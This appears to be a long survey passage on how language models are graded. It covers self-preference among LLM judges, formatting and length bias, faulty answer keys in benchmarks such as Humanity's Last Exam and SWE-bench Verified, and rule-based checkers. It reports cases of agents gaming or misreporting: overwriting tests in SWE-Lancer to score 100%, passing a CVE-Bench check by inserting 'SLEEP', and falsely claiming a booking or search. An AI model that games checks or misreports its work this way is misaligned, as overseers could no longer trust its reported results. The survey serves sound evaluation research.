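If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places, with an interval from 1.18 to 1.26, and every model favored its own answers. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at +2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at +0.32.

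A small part of this is arithmetic. When a judge moves its own answer up, other answers move down, so the models that wrote them seem to favor themselves more. If every judge favored itself equally, an average bias of 1.22 would mean that each had moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

Removing the five criteria did not eliminate the bias, which averaged 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Hiding the authors' names also gave little protection, since naming them on another sample reduced the bias from 1.24 places to 1.15. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

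How highly a judge ranks its own answers is a poor measure of bias, because the answers may be good. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer ahead of 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked Opus's answers best. Qwen 3.5 122B put its own ahead of only 30.2%, yet still ranked it 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. The physicians' review is incomplete, so we don't know whose rankings are closer to clinical opinion. A judge's higher ranking of its own answer could sometimes be correct, though it would be surprising if that were true for all eight judges.

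### Families of models

A developer who avoids having a model grade itself might still choose a judge from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem in *Who Judges Matters*, using models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded its own responses. Each judge chose the better of two answers, presented in both orders, without a reference answer. The judges made 9,312 judgments in total.

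To test whether judges favor their own model family, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes favoritism with quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge favored Qwen by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge didn't favor Yi at all, but the panel as a whole supported Qwen's answers most and Yi's least.

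| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The figures for Llama don't subtract exactly because of rounding. The average difference was 6.7 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The difference didn't shrink after adjusting for human opinions of which answer was better, although the two human annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they labeled.

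One likely cause of a judge's preference for its own model family is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word, and text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable to it, per piece, as text from other families. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which makes familiarity a plausible cause but doesn't prove it. A reference answer would not make the wording less familiar. However, a checker has less room to act on such a preference, because it decides only whether facts agree. It has the most room with partial answers, where it must decide how much is enough.

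A judge's preference for its own model family doesn't always change a ranking. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) had three language models grade seven systems on how safely they handled requests that posed a risk to children. After allowing for each judge's strictness and each system's failure rate, the odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response came from its own family. For example, if unrelated judges would reject 30% of a system's responses, a related judge would reject about 23%.

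The ranking nevertheless stayed broadly the same under different weightings of the judges, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with people, graded alone. The ranking was stable largely because the systems' failure rates differed so widely, from 2.3% to 58.0%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 had failure rates between 31.9% and 33.6%, so a bias of several points could easily have changed their order.

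### Formatting and length

A grader with no link to any of the systems can still favor one because of that system's writing style. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the study by Thakur and colleagues, tested five judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bold type and lists) and the other was plain prose. In the length test, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts.

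Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other answer. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
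| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting affected the judges' choices most. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The order of two identical answers made almost no difference, with scores no greater than 0.04. When Soumik cut some complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so a preference for long answers is sometimes justified.

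In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked an answer 1.31 places higher on average when it was twice as long. Some of that difference may reflect better content, since longer answers can cover more.

Grading against ground truth gives no reason to reward bold type, but the matching rule can reward length. If the rule accepts any output that contains the recorded fact, "It lasted 12 seconds, or perhaps 59" passes because it includes the correct figure. This rule gives a system that hedges by listing several answers an advantage over one that commits to a single answer, even when the checker applies it perfectly.

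Long reports can also mention a fact by chance. If each remark has a probability q of covering a checklist item, and the remarks are independent, the probability that at least one of n remarks covers it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, a report with 10 remarks covers the item 18% of the time, and one with 50 remarks covers it 64% of the time. Real remarks aren't independent, but reports with more remarks still have an advantage unless the rule penalizes padding or false statements.

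DDR-Bench has this problem to some extent, since it doesn't penalize irrelevant insights. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Next a larger reasoning budget, it averaged 12 rounds on the company reports instead of 28. Its round-by-round insights supported 36% of the items instead of 46%, but its final reports improved from 31% to 37%. The runs with more rounds may have scored higher on insights simply because they produced more of them, but they also gave the agent more chances to explore, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

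Other rules penalize length. The fire-safety checker tended to penalize details that weren't in the official reply, so its TPR would be lower for a system that writes at length than for a terse system with the same knowledge.

Answer length had little effect on error rates in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which used GPT-4o to grade responses to questions with verifiable answers. An extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 percentage points lower. The models trained to be warm wrote shorter answers than the originals, but controlling for length only reduced the estimated increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. GPT-4o also graded a version of itself, because it was one of the five models the researchers trained.

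### GPT-5 mini's roles in DDR-Bench

In DDR-Bench, GPT-5 mini extracted the facts for two of the three databases, checked whether agents had found the facts, compared the agents' insights that were not on the list of facts, and competed as an agent itself. It came seventh of 22 models, with an average accuracy of 34.6%. Any advantage it had was not enough to put it or any other OpenAI model ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first.

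The result can't rule out a smaller advantage. GPT-5 mini finished 2.4 points ahead of MiniMax-M2, and about two-thirds of the items were unsupported for both. An FPR about 3.5 points higher for GPT-5 mini than for MiniMax-M2 would alone account for the lead. GPT-5.2 was only 0.7 points ahead of Kimi K2, so slight leniency toward OpenAI's models could also have put it ahead. Such leniency is much less likely to explain Claude's nine-point lead over the runner-up.

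Extracting the facts could give GPT-5 mini an advantage even if it checks them perfectly. A model that picks out certain details from a doctor's notes may look for the same kinds of details when it explores the patient's data. The domain experts who screened the facts may not have added any that GPT-5 mini missed.

The third database, GLOBEM, offers a rough comparison, because its facts come from survey answers. GPT-5 mini's rank among the 22 models was lower there:

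| What the checker graded | MIMIC (extracted facts) | 10-K (extracted facts) | GLOBEM (survey facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-by-round insights | 3rd | 5th | 8th |
| Final reports | 6th | 5th | 12th |

We would expect this if extracting the facts helped GPT-5 mini, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5 mini may instead be worse at interpreting activity and sleep data, and most of the stronger models' scores on GLOBEM were close together and not far from chance.

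GPT-5 mini's grading had the least protection against self-preference when it compared unlisted insights, because there was no answer key and its own insights were sometimes among them. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges chose between two responses than when they graded each response separately. Hiding the agents' names, as Liu and colleagues did, would help only a little if the medical results carry over.

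### Testing the same graders with and without references

An experiment could measure how much a reference reduces self-preference by having the same models grade the same answers with and without the reference. At least three model families should take part, both as systems and as graders. People would first decide which answers are correct, without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers would then calculate each grader's true and false positive rates for its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of unrelated models.

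To test whether a reference removes this bias, researchers should keep the answers fixed and change the grader, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Suppose that without a reference, GPT-5 accepts 10% of its own wrong answers and unrelated graders accept 5% of the same answers. If both rates fall to 2% with a reference, the reference has improved accuracy and removed the bias. If they fall to 4% and 2%, all the graders have become more accurate and GPT-5's unearned lead has shrunk, but it is still twice as likely as the others to accept its own mistakes.

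To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between FPRs of 5% and 10%, the experiment would need about 430 wrong answers in each group compared, far more than GPT-5's 32 failures on IFEval. A system that is right 60% of the time would have to answer nearly 1,100 questions to produce 430 wrong answers.

The wrong answers should include mistakes that the grader makes itself, since it is most likely to override the reference on those. An unrelated model could also rewrite some answers in a neutral style without changing their facts. If self-preference disappeared after the rewriting, familiar wording would be the likely cause. If it disappeared only when the grader had the reference, mistakes shared by the grader and the system would be the more likely cause.

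For a benchmark like DDR-Bench, researchers would also need to vary which model writes the answer key. Models from several families could each extract facts from the same notes, and unrelated graders could then score every agent against every key. If agents scored higher on keys written by models from their own families, the choice of facts would be favoring them even before grading began.

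## Whether the answer key is correct and complete

Even a checker that matches answers perfectly reproduces every fault in its answer key. Expert screening, as in DDR-Bench, removes some faults, but audits of other keys have found many that their reviewers missed.

### Four faults

A reference answer can be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and found that two of the 25 recorded answers for a high-school multiple-choice exam were wrong. One listed three sampling methods as simple random, stratified and convenience, when the correct order was stratified, simple random and convenience, so a model that answered correctly would have lost the mark.

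A reference answer can also be one of several defensible answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, included a question about which noble gas made up the smallest share of matter on Earth in 2002. The recorded answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, objected that oganesson would probably be a solid and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. If only natural elements count, the answer is radon. A strict checker passes only systems whose answers match the writer's interpretation of the question.

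Some references were correct when written but are now out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, grades some browser tasks by looking for particular elements in a website's code. When websites changed, the grader could no longer find those elements, and Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculated that this made scores for the Chrome tasks 28% too low. Only agents that did the work correctly lost marks. An outdated key can also reward wrong answers. For example, a key written before South Korea's 2022 fire-safety reform would favor a model that had learned only the old law over one that knew the new law.

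Finally, a key may leave out important things that are harder to write down. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on tasks that include airline bookings. When a customer asks for a change that the airline's rules forbid, the right outcome is an unchanged booking, which an agent can also achieve by doing nothing. According to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the benchmark marks a do-nothing agent correct on 38% of airline tasks. A key that records only final answers also misses faulty reasoning, as in the Polish exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 worked solutions by models. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 contained a genuine error in the reasoning.

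### What happens when 5% of references are wrong

If 5% of references are wrong, a system that is always right scores 95%. A worse system can score higher by repeating the key's errors. Let w be the share of wrong references, a the system's accuracy on the other questions, and r the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer. With a perfect checker:

score = (1 − w) × a + w × r

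System A is always right. System B is right on 97% of the soundly keyed questions and repeats 80% of the key's errors:

A: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

B: 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.96

B is actually right at most 93% of the time, yet it scores one point higher than A. In the worst case, a system that repeats every error in the key could tie with A while being right only 90% of the time.

One HLE question shows how a system might share the answer key's mistakes. It asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the recorded answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use of ampules. A slide from a California pharmacy meeting can seem to apply the one-hour limit to ampules too. FutureHouse suspects that this slide misled the question's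 writer, and found that it often leads web-research systems to the same answer. Grading against this key therefore passes systems that trust the slide and fails those that read the standard carefully.

A system could also have memorized the published key, or share the key's mistakes because it belongs to the same family as the model that drafted it. Wrong reference answers based on a common misconception most hurt the systems strong enough to contradict them.

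Other errors affect all systems alike. If a typing error turns "12 seconds" into "12 hours", no competent system will repeat it. If 5% of references are wrong in this way, on questions no harder than the rest, a system that is right 60% of the time scores 57%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 85.5%. The better system loses more points, but the ranking stays the same.

If 5% of the references in an answer key are wrong, the errors can raise one model's score by at most five points and lower another's by at most five, so they can't reverse a true lead of more than 10 points. They can much more easily reverse small leads near the top of a benchmark. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes this point about the task of identifying which meaning of a word a writer intended. The best models now get more than nine in ten items right, so label errors can account for much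 of the difference between their scores.

### When models grade first and people settle the disagreements

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (May 2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues used models to find doubtful labels in two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. The labels record whether a summary of a news article contains anything the article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every summary and quoted any unsupported passage. When the two models and the original label didn't all agree, two of the researchers reviewed the case independently, then discussed any differences.

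The table below, worked out from their published percentages, gives the number of reviewed cases in which they overturned the original label.

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the dataset | 235 | 1,600 |
| Cases without full agreement | 41 | 242 |
| Cases reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| **Original label overturned** | **22** | **78** |
| When only GPT-5 Mini disagreed with it | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
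| When only Gemini disagreed with it | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| When both models disagreed with it | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |

The reviewers therefore rejected 9% of all the labels in QAGS-C. In SummEval they rejected 5% after reviewing fewer than half of the disputed cases, and the figure would be about 12% if they rejected labels at the same rate in the rest.

The corrections raised Gemini's accuracy more than GPT-5 Mini's. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini from 87.7% to 96.2%, so Gemini's lead grew from under two points to six. On SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues estimate gains of 2.3 points for GPT-5 Mini and 3.8 for Gemini, which leaves GPT-5 Mini just ahead. But they also assume that the 142 unreviewed cases resembled the reviewed ones. Under that assumption, the counts above imply gains of about 6 points for GPT-5 Mini and 11 for Gemini, which would put Gemini ahead.

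These error rates are probably too high for the disputed cases. The reviewers saw the models' explanations and may have found them persuasive. When the reviewers couldn't agree, the final label came from a vote that included the two models' verdicts, the same verdicts being checked. On the other hand, the method can't find a wrong label that matches both models' verdicts. Reviewers who saw the article and the summary but not the models' verdicts, and who also checked a sample of undisputed cases, would give a better estimate.

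### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and its reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. This combination is risky because a model can "fail" a question by giving the right answer when the key is wrong.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong references. A model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly, so the filter keeps the 194 it misses. The filter also keeps all 30 questions with wrong references if the model's answers never match those references. The share of wrong references then rises from 3% to 13% (30 of 224). *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents the same effect in image benchmarks, where selecting the images that models fail to classify also selects wrong labels.

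Several groups have since checked parts of HLE. The table also includes two easier exams for comparison. The figure for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, comes from Gema and colleagues (2024).

| Questions | Who checked them | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | 6.5% contained errors |
| High-school statistics exam | *Beyond Accuracy* | 2 of 25 references wrong (8%) |
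| HLE, whole public set | Phan and colleagues | 15.4% expert disagreement |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Phan and colleagues | 18% expert disagreement |
| HLE, text-only biology and chemistry | FutureHouse | 29% contradicted by published research |
| HLE, physics | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 16 of 99 references wrong |

The results for biology and chemistry differ partly because the groups counted differently. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, Phan and colleagues' figure rises from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Disagreement also doesn't always indicate an error. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of labels for medical text, distinguishes correctable mistakes (overlooking information or entering the wrong label) from differences of opinion.

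The most extensive revision is *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba. They sent every question to outside experts, had several models attempt it eight times, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and labeled the remaining 689 uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 reference answers were corrected.

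They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | All questions: original | All: revised | Changed questions: original | Changed: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
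| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The overall gains are roughly a quarter of the gains on the changed questions, so those questions must make up about a quarter of the set. The revisions didn't reverse the order of any two models overall, but they narrowed Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

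GPT-5.2 may have lost more marks for contradicting wrong reference answers, while Gemini and Opus 4.6 may have repeated some of the errors, perhaps because they had seen the published key. The scores can't confirm this, because some corrections changed only the wording of a question, and a model that guessed the intended meaning could have given the reference answer even before the correction. Publishing each model's answers to the questions where only the reference answer changed would show whether this happened.

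The team used models to help find errors, so it may have caught more of the errors that models disagree with than of those they also make, which would exaggerate the gains. Alibaba also makes Qwen, one of the models tested, but Qwen gained 8.2 points, slightly below the average of 9.0, so the revisions don't appear to have favored it.

Correcting a key can itself involve a contestable decision. One question concerns speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes each piece of text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asks how often the target accepts when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because the two calculations run differently on the hardware and round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because the method accepts a piece of text with probability:

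min(1, target's probability / draft's probability)

The two probabilities are equal in theory, so the result is 1. That is the better answer to a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who has measured the acceptance rate on real hardware could defend the original answer.

### Mismatches in tests of agents

The answer key for an agent often describes a sequence of actions or the state of a database, so it can be wrong in more ways than a one-line answer. *AgentSuite* (Suh et al., ICML 2026) presents an auditing method called COBA (component-based benchmark auditing). COBA divides each task into four parts: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rule. It uses fixed rules and a language model to look for inconsistencies between the parts. The paper reports that COBA's findings closely match those of expert reviewers, and that flawed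 tasks can change the outcome of an evaluation.

Checking each part of a benchmark separately isn't enough, since *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that every part can look reasonable by itself even when the parts don't fit together. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found such a mismatch in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records. MedAgentBench's tool for writing to a patient's record changes nothing, but the agent gets a message that the change succeeded, and the grader scores the text of the agent's request. An agent that reopened the record to confirm its work would find the change missing and might try again, while a simpler agent that didn't check would not.

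In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) searched for similar faults on a larger scale, using Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, all with ground truth of some kind. The model flagged a major problem in 25.7% of tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety, with medicine at 41.5%. The problems included wrong references, unclear instructions and missing software. Unclear instructions accounted for about two-thirds of the problems in mathematics.

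Some of the reported problems aren't real. People who reviewed 56 major ones fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly right. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by nearly 10% on two coding benchmarks, but removing hard tasks would raise scores even if those tasks had no errors.

### Whether errors get fixed

Supporters of checking can reply that critics can prove a reference wrong and get it corrected, which they can't do with a judge's score for tone. Corrections can be quick. *Beyond Accuracy* found the two wrong references in the statistics exam by reviewing every question that at most one model had answered correctly, and fixed both before analyzing the results. A developer who has kept the systems' outputs can also regrade them against a corrected key without rerunning the systems.

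Correcting HLE took much longer. Its organizers released it in January 2025 and paid people to report errors until March 21. They removed the confirmed errors and finalized the set at 2,500 questions on April 3, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). FutureHouse published its audit that July and released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. By September the organizers had added their own 18% estimate to their paper, which also describes an updated version called HLE-Rolling. The Alibaba revision followed in February 2026. The researchers who found 16 wrong physics references reported them to the organizers in a September 2026 paper, 17 months after the set was finalized. In the meantime, developers kept citing scores on the original questions.

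Maintainers may also leave a known error in place so that old and new scores remain comparable. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading text, had people audit 150 items after release and kept the one faulty item they found. One error in 150 does little harm, but the same policy would be hard to defend for a key like HLE's. Publishing a numbered new version and regrading old outputs against it would correct the error and keep scores comparable.

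The reply is therefore right that people can correct a wrong reference, but a correction helps only after someone finds the error and evaluators adopt the new key. Errors that models share are the hardest to find, because auditors often look first at questions that the models "failed". Developers can also correct a judge by measuring its biases and revising its rubric. A reference is harder to correct when experts can't reach a firm conclusion, as with 689 of the HLE questions, and outsiders can't correct it if the developer keeps the key private.

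## Whether code should do the matching instead of a language model

A developer who wants objectivity could go further than an LLM checker and grade with code alone. A program that compares an answer with a reference has no parametric knowledge that could override the reference and no model family to favor, and it gives the same grade on every run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* takes a milder position, recommending code where possible and a language model where necessary. Whether code is enough depends on what the developer wants to measure.

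### What each kind of check can settle

| Check | How it works | What it can settle | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares two strings character by character | Which option or code the system gave, if the question fixes the format | Rejects "12 s" for "12 seconds" |
| Normalized match | Removes differences in capitals, punctuation or notation, then compares | Whether two answers agree under the rules someone has written | Rejects 90° for 0.5π if no rule covers it |
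| Numeric tolerance | Accepts a number within a set distance of the reference | Whether a calculation came out right | Uses too narrow or too wide a margin |
| Unit tests | Run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results | Whether the program works on those inputs | Accept a program that fails on other inputs |
| Final-state check | Compares files or a database with the expected result after the agent finishes | Whether the agent changed what it had to change | Rejects a good outcome that nobody listed |

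A numerical tolerance that is too strict or too loose causes grading errors. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and several other faults and gave the agent less restrictive software, the score of its model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a mathematics grader that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. That margin might suit a measurement, but it is wrong for a question that requires an exact count.

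Final-state checks are most useful when an agent's account of its work may be false. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a program can catch this by checking the database. But in another booking task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the check marked its answer as a failure.

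### GroundEval and the unopened page

The final state doesn't show what evidence an agent used. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, grades that too, without a language model. The software records what the agent searches for, opens and cites. It then compares this record with a contract that a person has reviewed. The contract sets out where the agent must look, which records a given employee may open, and the date after which evidence doesn't count. The score combines the answer with the evidence trail:

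score = (answer weight × answer score + trail weight × trail score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate at which the agent's actions break the rules on access and dates. When v is 25%, the agent loses 44% of its score.

In one test, an agent had to find out whether anyone had created a certain page in a simulated company's Confluence wiki on March 2, 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it didn't exist, citing a meeting and a different page. Its answer score was 0 and its trail score was 0.273. The trail counts for 70% on questions about absence, so the combined score was 0.191. Two language models judged the same answer. Kimi K2.6 gave it 0.9 and ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Kimi even credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date".

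The judges saw only the question and the agent's written answer, so the case shows that a judge can reward a false account of a search when it cannot check that account. It doesn't show that the grader had to be a program, since a language model given the reference "the page exists" would very probably have marked the answer wrong. Flynt is most concerned with correct answers reached through evidence the agent should not have used, and this case is not an example of that. Flynt designed both the method and the simulated company, and gives judges' scores for this answer only. That is too little evidence to support the claim that such failures are "common rather than exceptional".

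In the wider results, which cover 96 questions, the same model often did better without access to the company's records than with it. Its answer score on questions about absence was 0.487 without the records and 0.359 with them, and on questions about cause and effect it was 0.220 without them and 0.063 with them. Until someone explains this, we can't be sure that the answer scores measure good use of evidence.

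Anthropic warns that grading an agent's exact sequence of steps penalizes valid approaches that nobody foresaw. Flynt's contracts don't prescribe a sequence, but they list places to search, so an agent that confirmed an absence by another sound method would still lose marks. The person who approves the contract also has plenty of discretion, even though the program that applies it has none.

### Tracing the numbers in AI-written papers

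*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared code with a language model at checking whether each number in a paper came from the result it was supposed to describe. Nine AI agents had run the experiments and written the papers. Searching an agent's files for the number isn't enough, because 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers that people identified did appear in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

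The program therefore works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores how many words each entry's label and location share with the sentence or table cell in the paper.
3. It repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly different numbers. It certifies the real number only if the score passes a fixed threshold and beats all the decoys.

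One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting and the program didn't certify the result.

The table compares methods on 129 numbers, 94 of which human annotators had traced to the right source. Precision is the share of accepted numbers that were traceable, and recall is the true-positive rate. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

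| Method | Precision | Recall | Untraceable numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 0.74 | 1.00 | 33 |
| Three-step program | 0.89 | 0.54 | 6 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 11 |
| Program and language model both accept | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1 |

The program and the language model had the same precision because the language model accepted more supported numbers as well as more unsupported ones. On the full set of labeled numbers, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, and the program accepted 7. The sample overrepresents numbers that the program had certified. After correcting for this on papers held back from development, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the program's precision at 0.95 and its recall at only 0.34. They warn against treating uncertified numbers as false, since annotators could trace most of these too.

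For a reader who wants to rely on a particular number, the program is the better choice, either alone or together with Claude. For comparing agents, the relevant measure is TPR − FPR, which is about 0.37 for the program and 0.66 for Claude on these 129 numbers. Claude would therefore preserve more of a true gap between two agents, if it treated them alike. There is some evidence that the program treats agents alike, since it certified 50% of the traceable numbers from one OpenAI agent and 49% of those from all the others. But the 50% is based on 34 numbers, so a difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

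Code can also help test a judge for bias. The benchmark's official judge was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's two agents passed its integrity checks most often, possibly because of self-preference. The program, which has no such bias, certified on average 76% and 63% of the numbers in those two agents' papers and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. The higher pass rates for OpenAI's agents therefore probably reflect a real difference, although the program finished checking only four papers by the top agent.

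### Correct answers in the wrong form

Code is usually right when it accepts a mathematical answer, but it rejects many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Results also depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict program rejects a formula identical to the reference, "f(x) = 2x", because the system used a formatting command to box it.

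These rejections can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that recall was lower for stronger models, because those models solve harder problems whose answers take forms the rules don't cover. For two reasoning models, recall averaged 0.92. Suppose a weaker system has a recall of 0.98, and neither system gets credit for wrong answers:

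Stronger system, right 85% of the time: 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.782

Weaker system, right 80% of the time: 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784

The weaker system finishes slightly ahead.

### Tests that misjudge agents

Unit tests and final-state checks avoid the problem of wording, but someone has to think of the right things to test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had faults in how they checked outcomes. The problems they reviewed made scores wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 20% could be reported as 40%.

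KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never their shape or memory layout, which made agents' success rate 31 percentage points too high. In CVE-Bench, agents attack websites, and the check for one kind of attack was whether the command "SLEEP" appeared in the database log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran, which inflated scores by 32.5%. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without completing any tasks. Grading with a language model doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. Zhu and colleagues also found that the language model grading some WebArena tasks accepted an empty reply as correct.

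SWE-bench Verified shows how hard good tests are to write. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and three software developers reviewed each one before its release. A system receives a description of a problem and edits the code. It passes if tests that failed before the edit now succeed and the project's other tests still do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults:

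- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One imports a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug, but the tests require fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of all 500 would be faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

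Narrow tests also favor systems that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, so an equally skilled system that hadn't seen the name would fail. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's later release.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good code either. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) bases that finding on reviews by maintainers of three of the twelve projects ("PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes to code). For 28.5% of the problems sampled in another study, which Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

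### Code first, then a language model

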